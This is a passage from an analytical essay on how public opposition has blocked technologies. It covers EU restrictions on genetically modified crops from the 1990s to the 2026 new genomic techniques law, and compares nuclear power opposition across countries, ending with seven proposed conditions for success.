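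None of these events showed that the GM food then on sale had harmed anyone. Just Food summarised an argument by the political scientists Diahanna Lynch and David Vogel that BSE had opened a "political window" for opponents of new food technology, with no parallel in the United States. If they are right, a trigger event can turn people against a technology by discrediting its regulators, even when the technology played no part in the event.

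### What Europeans told pollsters

The Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, asked about GM food in 1996 and 1999. Interviewers described it as using modern biotechnology to produce foods, for example to make them higher in protein, keep longer or taste different. Respondents said how far they agreed that this was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and that society should encourage it. Analysts used these answers to sort respondents into supporters and opponents, leaving out anyone without a clear view.

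Among those with a clear view, opposition rose in nearly every EU country, mostly by ten percentage points or more. It rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece, and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Opponents made up a smaller share of the whole population in each case, because many people had no firm opinion. But the question mentioned only benefits to consumers, which Monsanto's soy and maize did not offer. Opposition would probably have been higher if the question had been about those products.

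The timing of the surveys limits what they can show about causes. Interviewers carried out the first in the autumn of 1996, half a year after the BSE announcement, so the rise cannot include the announcement's immediate effect. The second came at the end of 1999, after supermarkets had dropped GM ingredients and governments had stopped approvals. Some people may have turned against GM food because their supermarket and government had rejected it.

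### Why the supermarkets gave in

In March 1998 the British supermarket chain Iceland announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. By the spring of 1999 all the major British supermarkets had made similar promises. In one week that April, Tesco, the largest of them, and the British arms of the food manufacturers Unilever and Nestlé announced that they would stop using GM ingredients. Retailers in several other countries did the same.

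British shoppers had at first been willing to buy GM food. From 1996, two supermarkets sold tomato purée made from GM tomatoes, clearly labelled and cheaper by weight than the ordinary kind. They sold about 1.8 million cans before withdrawing it in 1999. Shoppers who bought the purée benefited from the lower price. GM soy gave them no benefit they could notice, and biscuits made without it cost the same and were on the same shelf.

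Supermarkets had little to gain from GM soy and a lot to lose. Suppose a chain sells £100 million of food containing soy each year and makes a £3 million profit on it. If the GM ingredient cuts its costs by 0.1 percent of sales, the chain gains £100,000. If 4 percent of the customers for these foods buy them elsewhere, it loses £120,000, and more if they also move the rest of their shopping. A small minority is a greater threat to a supermarket than to a government, because people need much less conviction to change where they shop than to change the party they vote for.

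British chains also sold much of their food under their own names, so a scare about an ingredient would damage their reputation and not only a manufacturer's. They had no investment in the seeds. Schurman, in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, calls the industry's structure a primary reason for the movement's success. The Sentience Institute, which studies social movements, draws a similar lesson from the case: advocacy affects a technology more easily when buyers in the supply chain have more power over sellers than sellers have over buyers. Monsanto's direct customers were farmers, and it had no established relationship with the people who ate the food. It spent $5 million on a European advertising campaign in 1998, but public opinion kept getting worse.

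Replacing the soy was fairly easy at the time. Brazil, one of the largest exporters, had not yet legalised GM soybeans, so supermarkets could order conventional beans from there.

Campaigners in Britain and the United States used similar arguments. According to Schurman and Munro's *Targeting capital*, the American campaigners had a negligible impact, while the British movement "effectively closed" the market for GM food. It did so even though the British government remained friendly to the technology throughout.

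### National bans and the stop on approvals

On the continent, governments played a larger part. In April 1997 more than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering, almost five times as many as signed a petition for a nuclear-free Austria later that year. The Austrian government had banned Ciba-Geigy's maize two months earlier and went on to ban others. The EU's scientific committee found no new evidence to support Austria's bans on two types of maize. But Mann (1999) reported for Reuters that the Commission was unlikely to take Austria to court soon, with public suspicion of GM food growing.

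Green parties had meanwhile entered government in France, Italy and Germany. France, the only country to vote for the Ciba-Geigy maize in 1996, now led the opposition to new approvals. Environment ministers met in Luxembourg on 24 and 25 June 1999 to revise the 1990 directive. France and Greece wanted a formal moratorium. The other ministers refused, but European Voice (1999), a Brussels newspaper, reported officials as saying that approvals would probably stop in practice until new rules took effect.

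Twelve of the 15 governments signed one of two declarations at the meeting, while Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither. Europaudvalget, a Danish parliamentary committee, later reproduced both texts in *1999 Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering*. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would have new authorisations suspended until the Commission produced full rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden said they would authorise no product until someone had shown that it did no harm. No product could meet that standard if it were taken literally, because nobody can prove a complete absence of harm.

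The declarations are good evidence that public opinion influenced the decision. The five governments mentioned "the need to restore public and market confidence", and the seven began with the public's increasing concern. The governments were taking a legal risk by responding to the public, which makes these statements more credible than the usual claims to be listening. BioWorld reported that the Commission had insisted it had "a clear legal obligation" to go on processing applications. According to The Independent, France wanted wording that would protect countries from a lawsuit. Germany's environment minister, the Green politician Jürgen Trittin, told reporters that the arrangement would be a "de facto moratorium" but that ministers could not use that name for legal reasons, according to Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999).

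### When the moratorium began and ended

Sources date the start of the moratorium differently because they use different events to mark it. The EU approved its last GM crop in April 1998, as BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) noted. It approved its last GM product of any kind, a carnation, that October, which is the date the United States later used in its legal complaint. In the declarations of June 1999, governments turned the pause into a stated policy by announcing that they would not restart approvals.

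The moratorium's end date is also unclear. Trade judges confirmed that it lasted until August 2003, when their panel was set up, but they did not examine what happened after that. In 2003 the EU adopted the rules that the five governments had demanded. Food containing more than 0.9 percent of an approved GM ingredient had to carry a label, and a new agency, the European Food Safety Authority, assessed the risks. In the spring of 2004 ministers failed to reach a majority on Bt-11, an insect-resistant sweet corn whose application dated from 1998, according to Bionity's *Council fails to reach majority in favour of biotech sweet corn*. This time the Commission used its power and approved the corn in May. Its maker, Syngenta, did not bring it to European shops because it expected no demand.

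That approval covered food imports. The EU approved no genetically modified crops for planting between 1998 and 2010, when it allowed Amflora, a potato BASF designed to make industrial starch. BASF gave up on the potato two years later and moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe.

### The case at the World Trade Organization

The United States, Canada and Argentina began a case against the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. They challenged the moratorium, delays to 27 individual products, and the national bans. *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the US Trade Representative's record of the dispute, notes that the EU "categorically denied" that a moratorium existed.

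The panel ruled in September 2006 that the moratorium did exist. Five member states, the Commission or both had prevented approvals, according to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations information service on environmental law. The moratorium and the handling of 24 of the 27 products broke a WTO agreement on food safety and plant health because they caused undue delay. The national bans also broke the agreement because no proper risk assessment supported them.

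The complainants won a limited victory. The panel did not rule that GM food was safe or that Europe had to approve it, and it rejected most of their other legal claims. The EU could comply by processing applications faster, even if it then refused them. When the EU settled with Canada in 2009, the European Commission (2009) counted 21 authorisations since the panel began work. By December 2010 the number had risen to 34, but the WTO (2010) recorded an American complaint that there had been none since August. The United States had asked in January 2008 for permission to retaliate, then agreed to suspend the request. The American trade office still lists the case as pending.

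The ruling put even less pressure on the national bans. In June 2005, while the case was under way, the Commission had asked ministers to lift eight of them, in Austria, France, Germany, Greece and Luxembourg. Times Higher Education's *GMOs* (2005) reported that ministers rejected all eight proposals, the first time they had reached a qualified majority against the Commission on GM products. Luxembourg's minister counted 22 of the 25 member states on his side, according to Mahony's *Commissie en Raad clashen over toelating gen-gewassen*.

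### Letting each country refuse

Most later votes produced no qualified majority for or against a crop. Under the 2003 rules, the Commission then decided, so the voting system that had once helped opponents block a crop now made it hard for them to reject one. In February 2014, 19 of 28 governments voted against letting farmers plant maize 1507, an American insect-resistant variety, and only five voted for it. Even that was not enough to reject the maize, as Greens/EFA, the Green group in the European Parliament, complained in *GM maize authorisation*. The Commission could have approved the maize but did not.

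Governments had been discussing since 2010 whether to let each country decide for itself. France, Germany, Britain and Belgium blocked the idea in 2012, according to Greens/EFA's *Letter to Commissioner Dalli* (2012). It gained support after the vote on maize 1507 and became law in 2015. A country can now refuse a GM crop without claiming that it is dangerous, on grounds such as land use, the effect on farmers' livelihoods, or the cost of keeping GM and other crops apart. By autumn 2015, 17 countries had opted out, along with Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia.

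The law gave a secure legal basis to bans that the WTO panel had found scientifically unsupported. It applies only to planting. The Commission proposed a similar right to refuse imports of GM food and feed, but the Parliament rejected it because it would have broken up the EU's single market.

### GM feed from abroad

European farmers planted MON810 on about 50,000 hectares in 2023, nearly all of it in Spain. Ten years earlier, Spain alone had planted 137,000 hectares. Worldwide, GM crops covered about 210 million hectares in 2024, mostly in the United States, Brazil, Argentina, Canada and India, so Europe's share was about one hectare in 4,000.

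Europe depends heavily on other countries' GM crops. In the 2024–25 season the EU imported more than 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal, mainly to feed pigs, poultry and cattle. Most of it came from countries where nearly all soy is GM. Growing that much soy at three tonnes a hectare takes about 10 million hectares, some 200 times the area of GM maize in Europe.

EU law does not require a label on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed, so shoppers cannot avoid these products by reading the packet. Some British supermarkets promised for years to sell only poultry raised on non-GM feed. Four of them, including Tesco, dropped the promise in 2013, saying they could no longer get enough of this feed because Brazilian farmers had switched to GM soy. The abstract of an earlier paper, *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets*, attributes the campaigners' success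 to "peculiar circumstances" and predicts that changes in world agriculture will make that success harder to repeat.

### How much the public changed

The clearest evidence of what would have happened without the restrictions comes from Romania, where farmers were growing GM soy on more than 100,000 hectares before the country joined the EU in 2007. They then had to stop because the EU had never approved the crop for planting. Spain's experience also suggests that some European farmers wanted the technology. The main uncertainty is how many others would have followed, since MON810 is useful only where the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels into maize stems, is a serious pest. Herbicide-tolerant sugar beet and oilseed rape would have suited northern Europe better, and American farmers switched almost entirely to GM sugar beet within a few years.

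One rival explanation for Europe's refusal is that its biotechnology industry was weak. Lynch and Vogel cited estimates that the EU had 485 biotechnology companies with 39,000 employees in the late 1990s, compared with about 1,300 companies and 153,000 employees in the United States. European politicians therefore had fewer jobs to protect, which explains why they gave way easily but not why they came under pressure. The desire to protect European farmers from American imports probably mattered less than people often suppose, because the moratorium did not affect the large imports of approved soy and it denied new seeds to Europe's own farmers.

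Stephan, in *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs*, argues that culture as well as politics explains why Europe and the United States took different courses. But deep cultural differences are hard to reconcile with the history in Lynch and Vogel's *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, American health and environmental rules were generally stricter than European ones, and it was American regulators whom critics accused of giving in to public fear. Europeans became more cautious later, as scandals reduced their trust in regulators.

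Without organised opposition, the EU would almost certainly have kept approving crops after 1998, because its laws required it to and the Commission wanted to. The campaign probably had more lasting influence here than in the American airliner case, where weak economics would have limited the technology anyway. But it mostly affected planting and what supermarkets sold. It delayed feed imports of new varieties by a few years.

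### Whether the refusal was justified

Scientific reviews have consistently found that approved GM foods are as safe to eat as their conventional equivalents. A US National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2000 that moving genes between species was not dangerous in itself, though it recommended long-term studies. In 2016 the National Academies reviewed about 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence of greater risk to health. The European Commission reached a similar conclusion in 2010 from more than 130 EU-funded research projects. Few of the studies followed people over decades, but Americans have eaten these foods since the 1990s without any detectable effect on patterns of disease.

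The environmental evidence is more mixed. Bt crops have let many farmers use less insecticide. Herbicide-tolerant crops encouraged such heavy use of one weedkiller, glyphosate, that resistant weeds spread across the Americas. From 2000 the British government ran farm trials with a herbicide-tolerant GM variety in one half of each field and a conventional variety in the other. The GM halves had fewer weeds, seeds and insects when the crop was sugar beet or oilseed rape, and more when it was maize. The losses occurred because the weedkiller worked so well, not because of the added gene. Farmland birds eat the seeds and insects, so a government could reasonably have refused the beet even though it was safe to eat.

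Estimates of what Europe gave up are moderate. In 2014 the economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies from around the world and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22 percent and cut pesticide use by 37 percent on average. The gains were larger in developing countries, and European farmers, who already control pests well, would have gained less. According to a 2011 estimate, EU farmers lost €443 million to €929 million in income a year, which is under 0.3 percent of the value of their output. In 2022 Qaim and two researchers at an American institute that favours new farm technology estimated that widespread planting of GM crops in Europe would have cut greenhouse gas emissions by 33 million tonnes a year, or 7.5 percent of the emissions from EU farming. Most of that reduction depends on the assumption that higher yields in Europe would mean less forest cleared elsewhere.

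Europe's refusal may also have harmed poorer countries. During a food shortage in 2002, Zambia turned away American maize because some of it was GM. Its government cited health fears, and officials in the region also worried about losing exports to Europe.

Many opponents do not base their case on food safety. The Austrian environmental group GLOBAL 2000 argues in *Gentechnik* (2026) that patents let agricultural corporations control seed and food, at the expense of small farms and the diversity of varieties. A feeding trial cannot settle that objection. But strict approval rules may have strengthened that control, because only large companies can afford the years of testing the rules require. Patent and competition law would also address corporate power more directly than refusing to approve crops.

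The argument from choice is stronger against unlabelled imports than against planting. People who want to avoid GM food for any reason, including one that scientists reject, can reasonably ask to know what they are buying. Once food was labelled, they could avoid GM products whatever other people bought. GM fields can still affect neighbours, because pollen drifts and an organic farmer whose maize tests positive for GM material may have to sell it for less. Several countries therefore require a minimum distance between GM and conventional maize, which restricts farmers less than a ban.

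Uncertainty was a better reason for caution in 1999 than it is now. Commercial planting was only a few years old, and regulators had just been badly wrong about BSE. The evidence on food safety has since become much stronger, but most of the bans remain.

### The 2026 law on new genomic techniques

Breeders now have tools that can change a plant's DNA without adding any from an unrelated species. The best known is CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place. A breeder can use it to switch off or rewrite one of the plant's own genes (targeted mutagenesis), or to insert a gene from a plant it could cross with naturally (cisgenesis). EU law calls these methods new genomic techniques (NGTs). The EU's Court of Justice ruled in July 2018 that plants from new methods of mutagenesis fell under the existing GM law, which requires a long approval process and labels.

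In July 2023, the Commission proposed separate rules for plants made with new genomic techniques, and the Parliament and the Council adopted them on 17 June 2026. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) explains that the law divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes, of kinds that conventional breeding could also produce. Once officials verify this, the law treats them like conventional plants. Category 2 plants have more extensive changes and still need a risk assessment and a permit. Crops with genes from unrelated species, such as MON810, remain under the old law.

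At the Parliament's request, plants that tolerate herbicides or make their own insecticide cannot enter category 1, according to *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, Europe Sun's reprint of the Parliament's announcement. Europeans rejected crops with these two traits in the 1990s. Supporters of the law instead talk about drought-tolerant maize, disease-resistant potatoes and wheat with less gluten, some of which shoppers would have a reason to want.

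The biggest change for opponents is that food from category 1 plants will not be labelled. The seed will be, so farmers can avoid it. ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), a statement by the Austrian association for GM-free food, objects that most NGT products will be exempt from the rules on labelling and tracing. Supermarkets gave in during the 1990s because customers could choose another product, but customers cannot put the same pressure on them if they cannot tell the products apart.

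The issue also seems to matter less to voters than it once did. In a 2022 Eurobarometer, 26 percent of EU citizens named GM ingredients as a concern about food, and 8 percent named genome editing. Comparing these figures with those from 2010, when about two thirds said they were worried about GM food, exaggerates the change, because the 2010 survey asked about each worry in turn, while later ones asked people to pick their main concerns from a list. *Review 606* from GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM food, concedes that the industry has been gaining ground in recent years but adds that the restrictions on older GM crops have survived.

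Opponents are challenging the law in court. Slovakia's government decided on 2 September 2026 to sue, and the prime minister, Robert Fico, cited fears for health and said the law was all about business, according to Týden.cz's *Fico* (2026). More than 300 organisations and public figures had asked for the lawsuit, GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports. A German organic plant breeding association and others have brought a second case.

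These lawsuits do not suspend the law, which entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, NGT plants remain under the existing GM rules, according to the European Commission. The Commission still has to specify what breeders must submit to prove that a plant belongs in category 1.

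## Where similar opposition failed, and what made the difference

French protesters fought nuclear power as hard as German ones did, but France went on to get most of its electricity from reactors. American campaigners raised much the same objections to GM crops as Europeans did, yet more than 90 percent of American soybeans and maize are now GM. An explanation of why opposition succeeded in the four cases also has to account for why it failed in these two.

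### Eighteen nuclear programmes

Kolb's comparison of 18 rich democracies ends before the Chernobyl accident, so the accident cannot explain the differences between them. The table's last column shows how much of its planned nuclear programme each country gave up.

The other columns show possible causes. Movement strength combines local resistance with mass protest. Elite conflict is 0 where the parties agreed on nuclear power, 1 where only a minor party opposed it, 2 where a major party attached conditions to its support, and 3 where a major party opposed it. Openness adds up six features of the political system, including federalism, strong courts and referendums. Net opposition is the percentage of opponents minus the percentage of supporters, mostly in polls from 1978 to 1984.

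| Country | Movement strength (0–8) | Elite conflict (0–3) | Openness (0–12) | Net opposition (points) | Programme stopped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 4 | 2 | 3 | +1 | 100 |
| Denmark | 5 | 2 | 4 | +16 | 100 |
| Ireland | 5 | 3 | 1 | +24 | 100 |
| Luxembourg | 4 | 3 | 2 | +10 | 100 |
| Norway | 5 | 2 | 2 | +72 | 100 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 3 | 5 | +17 | 60 |
| Switzerland | 7 | 2 | 10 | −1 | 44 |
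| United States | 7 | 2 | 8 | +1 | 40 |
| Spain | 5 | 3 | 5 | +10 | 39 |
| West Germany | 8 | 2 | 8 | −4 | 34 |
| Italy | 3 | 2 | 7 | −4 | 25 |
| Finland | 2 | 1 | 4 | +11 | 20 |
| Sweden | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 8 |
| Belgium | 1 | 1 | 4 | +9 | 0 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| France | 8 | 0 | 1 | −14 | 0 |
| Japan | 3 | 1 | 3 | −27 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 1 | 0 | −13 | 0 |

Elite conflict best distinguishes the countries where opposition succeeded from those where it failed. All twelve countries that scored 2 or 3 on it lost part of their programme, and all but Sweden lost at least a quarter. Of the six countries that scored 0 or 1, only Finland lost any of its programme.

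Kolb measured these connections with a statistic called Kendall's tau-b, which is based on comparing each pair of countries to see whether the one with more elite conflict, for example, also lost more of its programme. A value of 1 means the two rankings always agree, −1 means they always disagree, and 0 means they are unrelated. Across all 18 countries, the value was 0.63 for elite conflict, 0.57 for public opinion and only 0.11 for openness. For movement strength it was 0.34, which is weak enough that it could be due to chance.

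In Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, opponents only had to prevent the first reactor. Without these countries, the figure for openness rises to 0.51 and the figure for opinion falls to 0.43 among the remaining 14, while the figure for elite conflict stays at 0.59. Kolb argues that once a government has invested in reactors, opponents have to obstruct construction, which requires courts, state governments or referendums.

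The study therefore describes two routes to success. In countries such as Denmark, Ireland and the Netherlands, the public was hostile and elites were divided. In West Germany, Italy, Switzerland and the United States, public opinion was about evenly split, but open institutions gave opponents many ways to cause delay. Both routes seem to require some elite conflict, since all four countries with open institutions scored 2 on that measure.

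Denmark and Ireland show how the first route worked. Denmark's government supported a first reactor until August 1976, when the prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, saw polls showing strong opposition and said that nuclear power would need broad public support. In Ireland, about 15,000 people came to an anti-nuclear festival near the planned site at Carnsore Point in August 1978. The main opposition party dropped its commitment to nuclear power in May 1980. The energy minister postponed the plant the same month, and nobody revived it. Protest may not have been the only cause, since weak demand for electricity had already delayed the Irish plant once.

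Opposition to nuclear power achieved little in Belgium and Sweden, where the public and a major party were not both against it. More Belgians opposed nuclear power than supported it, but no major party joined them, and every planned reactor ran. In Sweden a major party did oppose nuclear power, but slightly more of the public supported it than opposed it, and the country lost only 8 percent of its programme. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a later study of Western Europe, likewise argues that neither a critical public nor large protests are enough to change policy.

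Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, reached a similar result by another method. They looked for combinations of conditions that preceded policy changes in Italy, Switzerland and the United States between 1975 and 1995. Protest alone did not change policy on nuclear power, the environment or the military. Nuclear policy changed after only two of the eight periods they examined. These were Italy in 1986, which had strong protest and hostile public opinion, and Switzerland in 1988 and 1989, which had hostile public opinion and allies in parliament but little protest.

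Kolb's numbers warrant caution. One researcher scored the elites from a reading of the literature, already knowing how each conflict had ended. Luxembourg's single planned plant counts as much as the American programme of more than 200 reactors. The four countries that had not started building were also small, with divided elites and hostile publics, so the statistics cannot fully separate these causes.

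Public opinion may also be partly a result of whether opposition succeeds. *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, by Koopmans and Duyvendak, compares surveys from 1978 and 1987. In 1978, opponents of nuclear power outnumbered supporters in France and Belgium, while supporters led by 24 points in Italy and by 3 in Denmark. France and Belgium then expanded nuclear power beyond their 1974 plans, and opposition there shrank. Italy and Denmark ended up with no nuclear power, and by 1987 opponents led by 46 points in Italy and 49 in Denmark. Koopmans and Duyvendak infer that people stop seeing a technology as a problem once they have no hope of stopping it.

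This explains France better than Italy or Denmark. Giugni and Yamasaki report that 60 percent of Italians already opposed nuclear power in 1984, three years before the country voted on it. The Danish prime minister was reacting to hostile polls in 1976, although surveys from those years gave very different margins. Public opinion and policy probably influenced each other.

### Kitschelt's explanation and its critics

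Before this study, researchers mostly attributed the differences to political institutions. Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compared how easily outsiders could get their demands heard in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany, and how well each state could carry out a policy it had chosen. Kitschelt classed Sweden as open and strong, the United States as open and weak, France as closed and strong, and West Germany as closed and weak.

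In this account, opponents lobby, petition and take part in official procedures when they can get a hearing, and are more likely to occupy building sites when they can't. The state's strength influences the result. A strong state can push its programme through, as France did, or change course if it is also open to persuasion, as Sweden was. A weak state can do neither reliably, so its programme stalls amid licensing disputes and rising costs.

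A lack of strong oil companies does not fully explain why some governments protected nuclear power. Kitschelt considered this rival explanation, which fits France and the United States, but West Germany and Sweden also had weak energy industries, and both retreated from their nuclear plans. Kolb likewise found no connection between dependence on imported energy and what the movements achieved.

Kitschelt treated lawsuits as a tactic for open political systems, so French opponents should have filed few of them. Hilson argues in *Critiquing Kitschelt* that this underestimates French litigation and that the error invalidates the theory. Relative to the number of reactors, French opponents sued about as often as German ones, but French judges dismissed far more of the cases. The error therefore weakens Kitschelt's explanation of tactics more than his explanation of results. *Campaigns, skirmishes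 and battles* (1990), which compares the United States, France and West Germany, also finds the theory too simple to explain the variety of groups and tactics.

Researchers also disagree on the more basic question of which countries are open. Kolb's index puts West Germany among the most open countries and Sweden close to France, whereas Kitschelt considered West Germany closed and Sweden open. Much of the disagreement comes from how they define openness. Independent courts and powerful regions raise a country's openness in Kolb's index, but Kitschelt counted them mainly as limits on what the state could carry out. It is safer to say that German opponents had courts and state governments they could use against a project than to call the whole system open or closed.

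### France and West Germany

The French movement started earlier than the German one. About 15,000 people rallied against a planned nuclear plant in 1971, four years before the occupation at Wyhl. In 1974, after the oil crisis, the government announced an enormous programme to build nuclear plants. At least 40,000 people marched on the reactor site at Creys-Malville in July 1977, where protesters fought with the police and one protester died. The movement lost much of its credibility afterwards and never fully recovered.

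Violence also broke out at Brokdorf in West Germany in late 1976, but there it led state branches of the SPD and the FDP, which governed the country together, to oppose nuclear power. The government then made new plants conditional on a workable plan for their waste, and the authorities issued no construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982. In France, the Socialists were divided and argued mainly about who should own the industry and profit from it. They also had less to fear from a small green party, because France did not elect its parliament by proportional representation.

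The courts also gave German opponents a better chance than French ones. A 1976 German law allowed a nuclear plant to be licensed only if its operator had taken every precaution that science and technology made possible, and judges could examine whether it had. France had no comparable law, and its judges mainly checked whether officials had followed the correct procedure. Opponents sued over more than 14 planned French plants between 1975 and 1981. They lost nearly every case, and an appeal court soon overturned one of their few wins.

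The French Socialists won power in 1981 and cancelled a planned nuclear plant at Plogoff in Brittany, where local resistance had been fierce, but they kept almost all of the rest of the nuclear programme. Plogoff shows that protesters could win when a new government could satisfy them by giving up one site.

The 1986 Chernobyl accident was close to a natural experiment because it affected both West Germany and France. Koopmans and Duyvendak counted protests before and after it and found a surge in West Germany but only a small increase in France. German authorities at Kehl told people not to eat the local lettuces, while officials across the Rhine in Strasbourg declared very similar lettuces harmless. Average fallout was lower in France, but radiation in some places there was up to 400 times the normal level.

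German opponents were already campaigning against the Wackersdorf reprocessing plant, and 80,000 people had demonstrated there less than a month before the Chernobyl accident. The federal government said there was no acute danger, but state and local authorities contradicted it by closing playgrounds and swimming pools. In France, the authorities claimed that the radioactive cloud had stopped at the border, and no major party challenged them. The Dutch and Swiss governments calmed protest by postponing decisions on new reactors.

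### GM crops in the United States

GM crops spread in the United States even though many Americans distrusted GM food. In an ABC News poll of June 2001, 52 percent of Americans thought it was unsafe and 93 percent wanted the government to require labels. But few acted on these views, and American opponents also had fewer ways to get GM food rejected.

In 1986 the US federal government decided to regulate GM products under the laws that already covered food, pesticides and plants. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration said GM food needed no special label if it was essentially the same as ordinary food. The US had no equivalent of the European vote in which a few governments could block a crop. Both main parties supported the technology, and the regulators had not recently been through a scandal like BSE.

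Farmers also adopted the seeds quickly. GM soybeans went from a tiny share of the American harvest in 1996 to about half of the planted area in 1999, the year the European campaign peaked. By then a ban would have hurt many thousands of farmers, and grain companies had no cheap way to separate GM beans from conventional ones.

The United States had its own scare in September 2000, when campaigners found StarLink, a GM maize, in taco shells. Regulators had approved it only for animals because they feared it might cause allergies in people. Companies recalled some 300 products, and the maker withdrew the seed. But farmers went on planting other GM maize, and the scare did not lead to a moratorium.

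American opposition did succeed where a few buyers could refuse a crop. Monsanto stopped selling an insect-resistant potato in 2001, after fast-food chains and the companies that made their fries told growers around 2000 that they did not want it. The company shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat in May 2004, after buyers in Japan and Europe warned that they might reject American shipments. Campaigners were less successful with the general public. In 2012 Californians rejected compulsory GM labels by 51 to 49 percent, after companies spent about $45 million opposing them.

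### Stops that governments later loosened

Some victories over nuclear power lasted only until the political majority changed. In March 1980 Swedes chose between three proposals to eventually end nuclear power, and parliament set 2010 as the final date. But two of the three allowed the country to complete its twelve reactors first, and it did. The government forced only two of them to close, in 1999 and 2005. In June 2010 parliament voted by 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones, and in January 2024 it removed the limit of ten reactors.

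Italy's decision has held for longer. All the major parties except the Christian Democrats turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl, according to Giugni and Yamasaki. The Christian Democrats followed just before a referendum in November 1987, hoping to make the vote matter less. The last reactors closed by 1990. A later government passed a law to bring nuclear power back, but 94 percent of voters rejected the plan in June 2011, three months after Fukushima. In February 2025 the cabinet approved another bill to allow reactors.

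Opponents of nuclear power in Belgium stopped nothing in the years Kolb studied, but green parties later joined the government and obtained a phase-out law in January 2003. It limited each reactor to 40 years of operation, which would have closed the last one in 2025. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government decided to keep two reactors running for ten more years. Parliament repealed the phase-out in May 2025 by 102 votes to 8. Even so, five of the country's seven reactors had closed by the end of that year.

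Switzerland has changed its policy on new nuclear plants more than once. Voters approved a ten-year moratorium in 1990, refused to extend it in 2003 and banned new plants in 2017. In August 2025 the government proposed lifting that ban.

Sweden and Belgium set closing dates for their nuclear plants many years ahead, which gave later parliaments time to cancel those dates. Parties were often willing to do so. A party that gives in to protesters for electoral reasons can later reverse its position for the same reasons, and Müller, Thurner and Schulze (2017), in *Conclusion*, found that Europe's mainstream parties had been "remarkably flexible" about nuclear power when government office was at stake.

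### How predictable public opposition is

Public opposition has also restrained technologies outside these cases. AI Impacts is a group that studies how AI may develop. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on a staff researcher's studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. Geoengineering means deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most research. In human challenge trials, doctors infect volunteers to test a vaccine. No one ran such a trial for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines tested in other ways.

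AI Impacts concludes that public opposition is powerful but "does not seem easy to predict or steer". Chernobyl was a strong argument for building reactors more responsibly, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish them. The different reactions in neighboring countries also support this conclusion. The accident turned people against nuclear power in West Germany, but mostly not in France.

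Two other findings help explain why some technologies stay blocked. Regulators take the blame for approving harmful technologies but rarely for rejecting useful ones. A blocked technology also improves more slowly, because companies build fewer examples and learn less from them. It stays expensive and poorly understood, which gives people more reasons to reject it.

The article describes some of these lessons as very speculative. It covers only technologies that people held back from, so it is poor evidence of how often opposition succeeds. The main uncertainty it states is whether anyone was strongly tempted to pursue them. For instance, an earlier covid vaccine would have saved many lives, but its manufacturer might not have earned much more from it.

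### Seven conditions

The successes and failures together suggest seven conditions that help opponents stop a technology when many people already object to it.

Opponents need a decision that a public body or a few buyers control, and they need to be able to influence whoever makes it. Congress could refuse to fund the airliner, and fast-food chains could refuse a potato. Control was also centralized in France, where a state-owned company built the reactors under a government plan, but opponents had too little influence over the people in charge.

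Opponents gain influence when elites are divided. This factor has the strongest support in Kolb's figures, and it was missing in France over nuclear power and in the United States over GM crops. The Swedish case shows that it is not enough on its own.

A tolerable substitute makes a technology easier to refuse. Airline passengers already had ordinary jets, and British supermarkets could buy conventional soy from Brazil. The substitute does not have to be good for society. Germany, for example, replaced much of its nuclear power with coal. American farmers also had a substitute in conventional seed, but they preferred genetically modified seed.

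It also helps opponents if few people already depend on the technology. Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway had no reactors to close, and opponents there won completely. Germany is the exception among the four main cases because its reactors were already running. But households could not tell which power station their electricity came from, and the heaviest direct losses fell on a handful of companies that the government could compensate.

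People are easier to mobilise against a harm they can picture. Oklahoma City's residents had heard sonic booms, and anyone could imagine a reactor accident. A trigger event can make the harm easier to picture, but the campaigns against the supersonic airliner and the Zwentendorf reactor succeeded without one. A frightening event may also change very little, as with Chernobyl in France and StarLink in the United States.

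Refusing a technology can work despite foreign competition. Austria lost little when its neighbours built reactors, because a power station mostly serves its own region. Supporters of the American supersonic airliner argued that the United States would fall behind Concorde, but opponents could answer that Concorde would lose money. European livestock farmers had a stronger argument because they competed with foreign producers who used cheap GM feed, and Europe continued to import that feed.

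Finally, opponents need enough time to act before the technology becomes irreversible. Reactors take years to plan and build, so campaigners knew about most plants long before they opened. A reactor can also close after decades of use, which is why German opponents could still win in 2011. GM varieties, by contrast, made up half of the American soybean crop within about three years of their introduction.

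The table applies the seven conditions to the four main cases. The ratings are judgements, and some are open to dispute.

| Condition | American airliner | Zwentendorf | German nuclear exit | GM crops in Europe |
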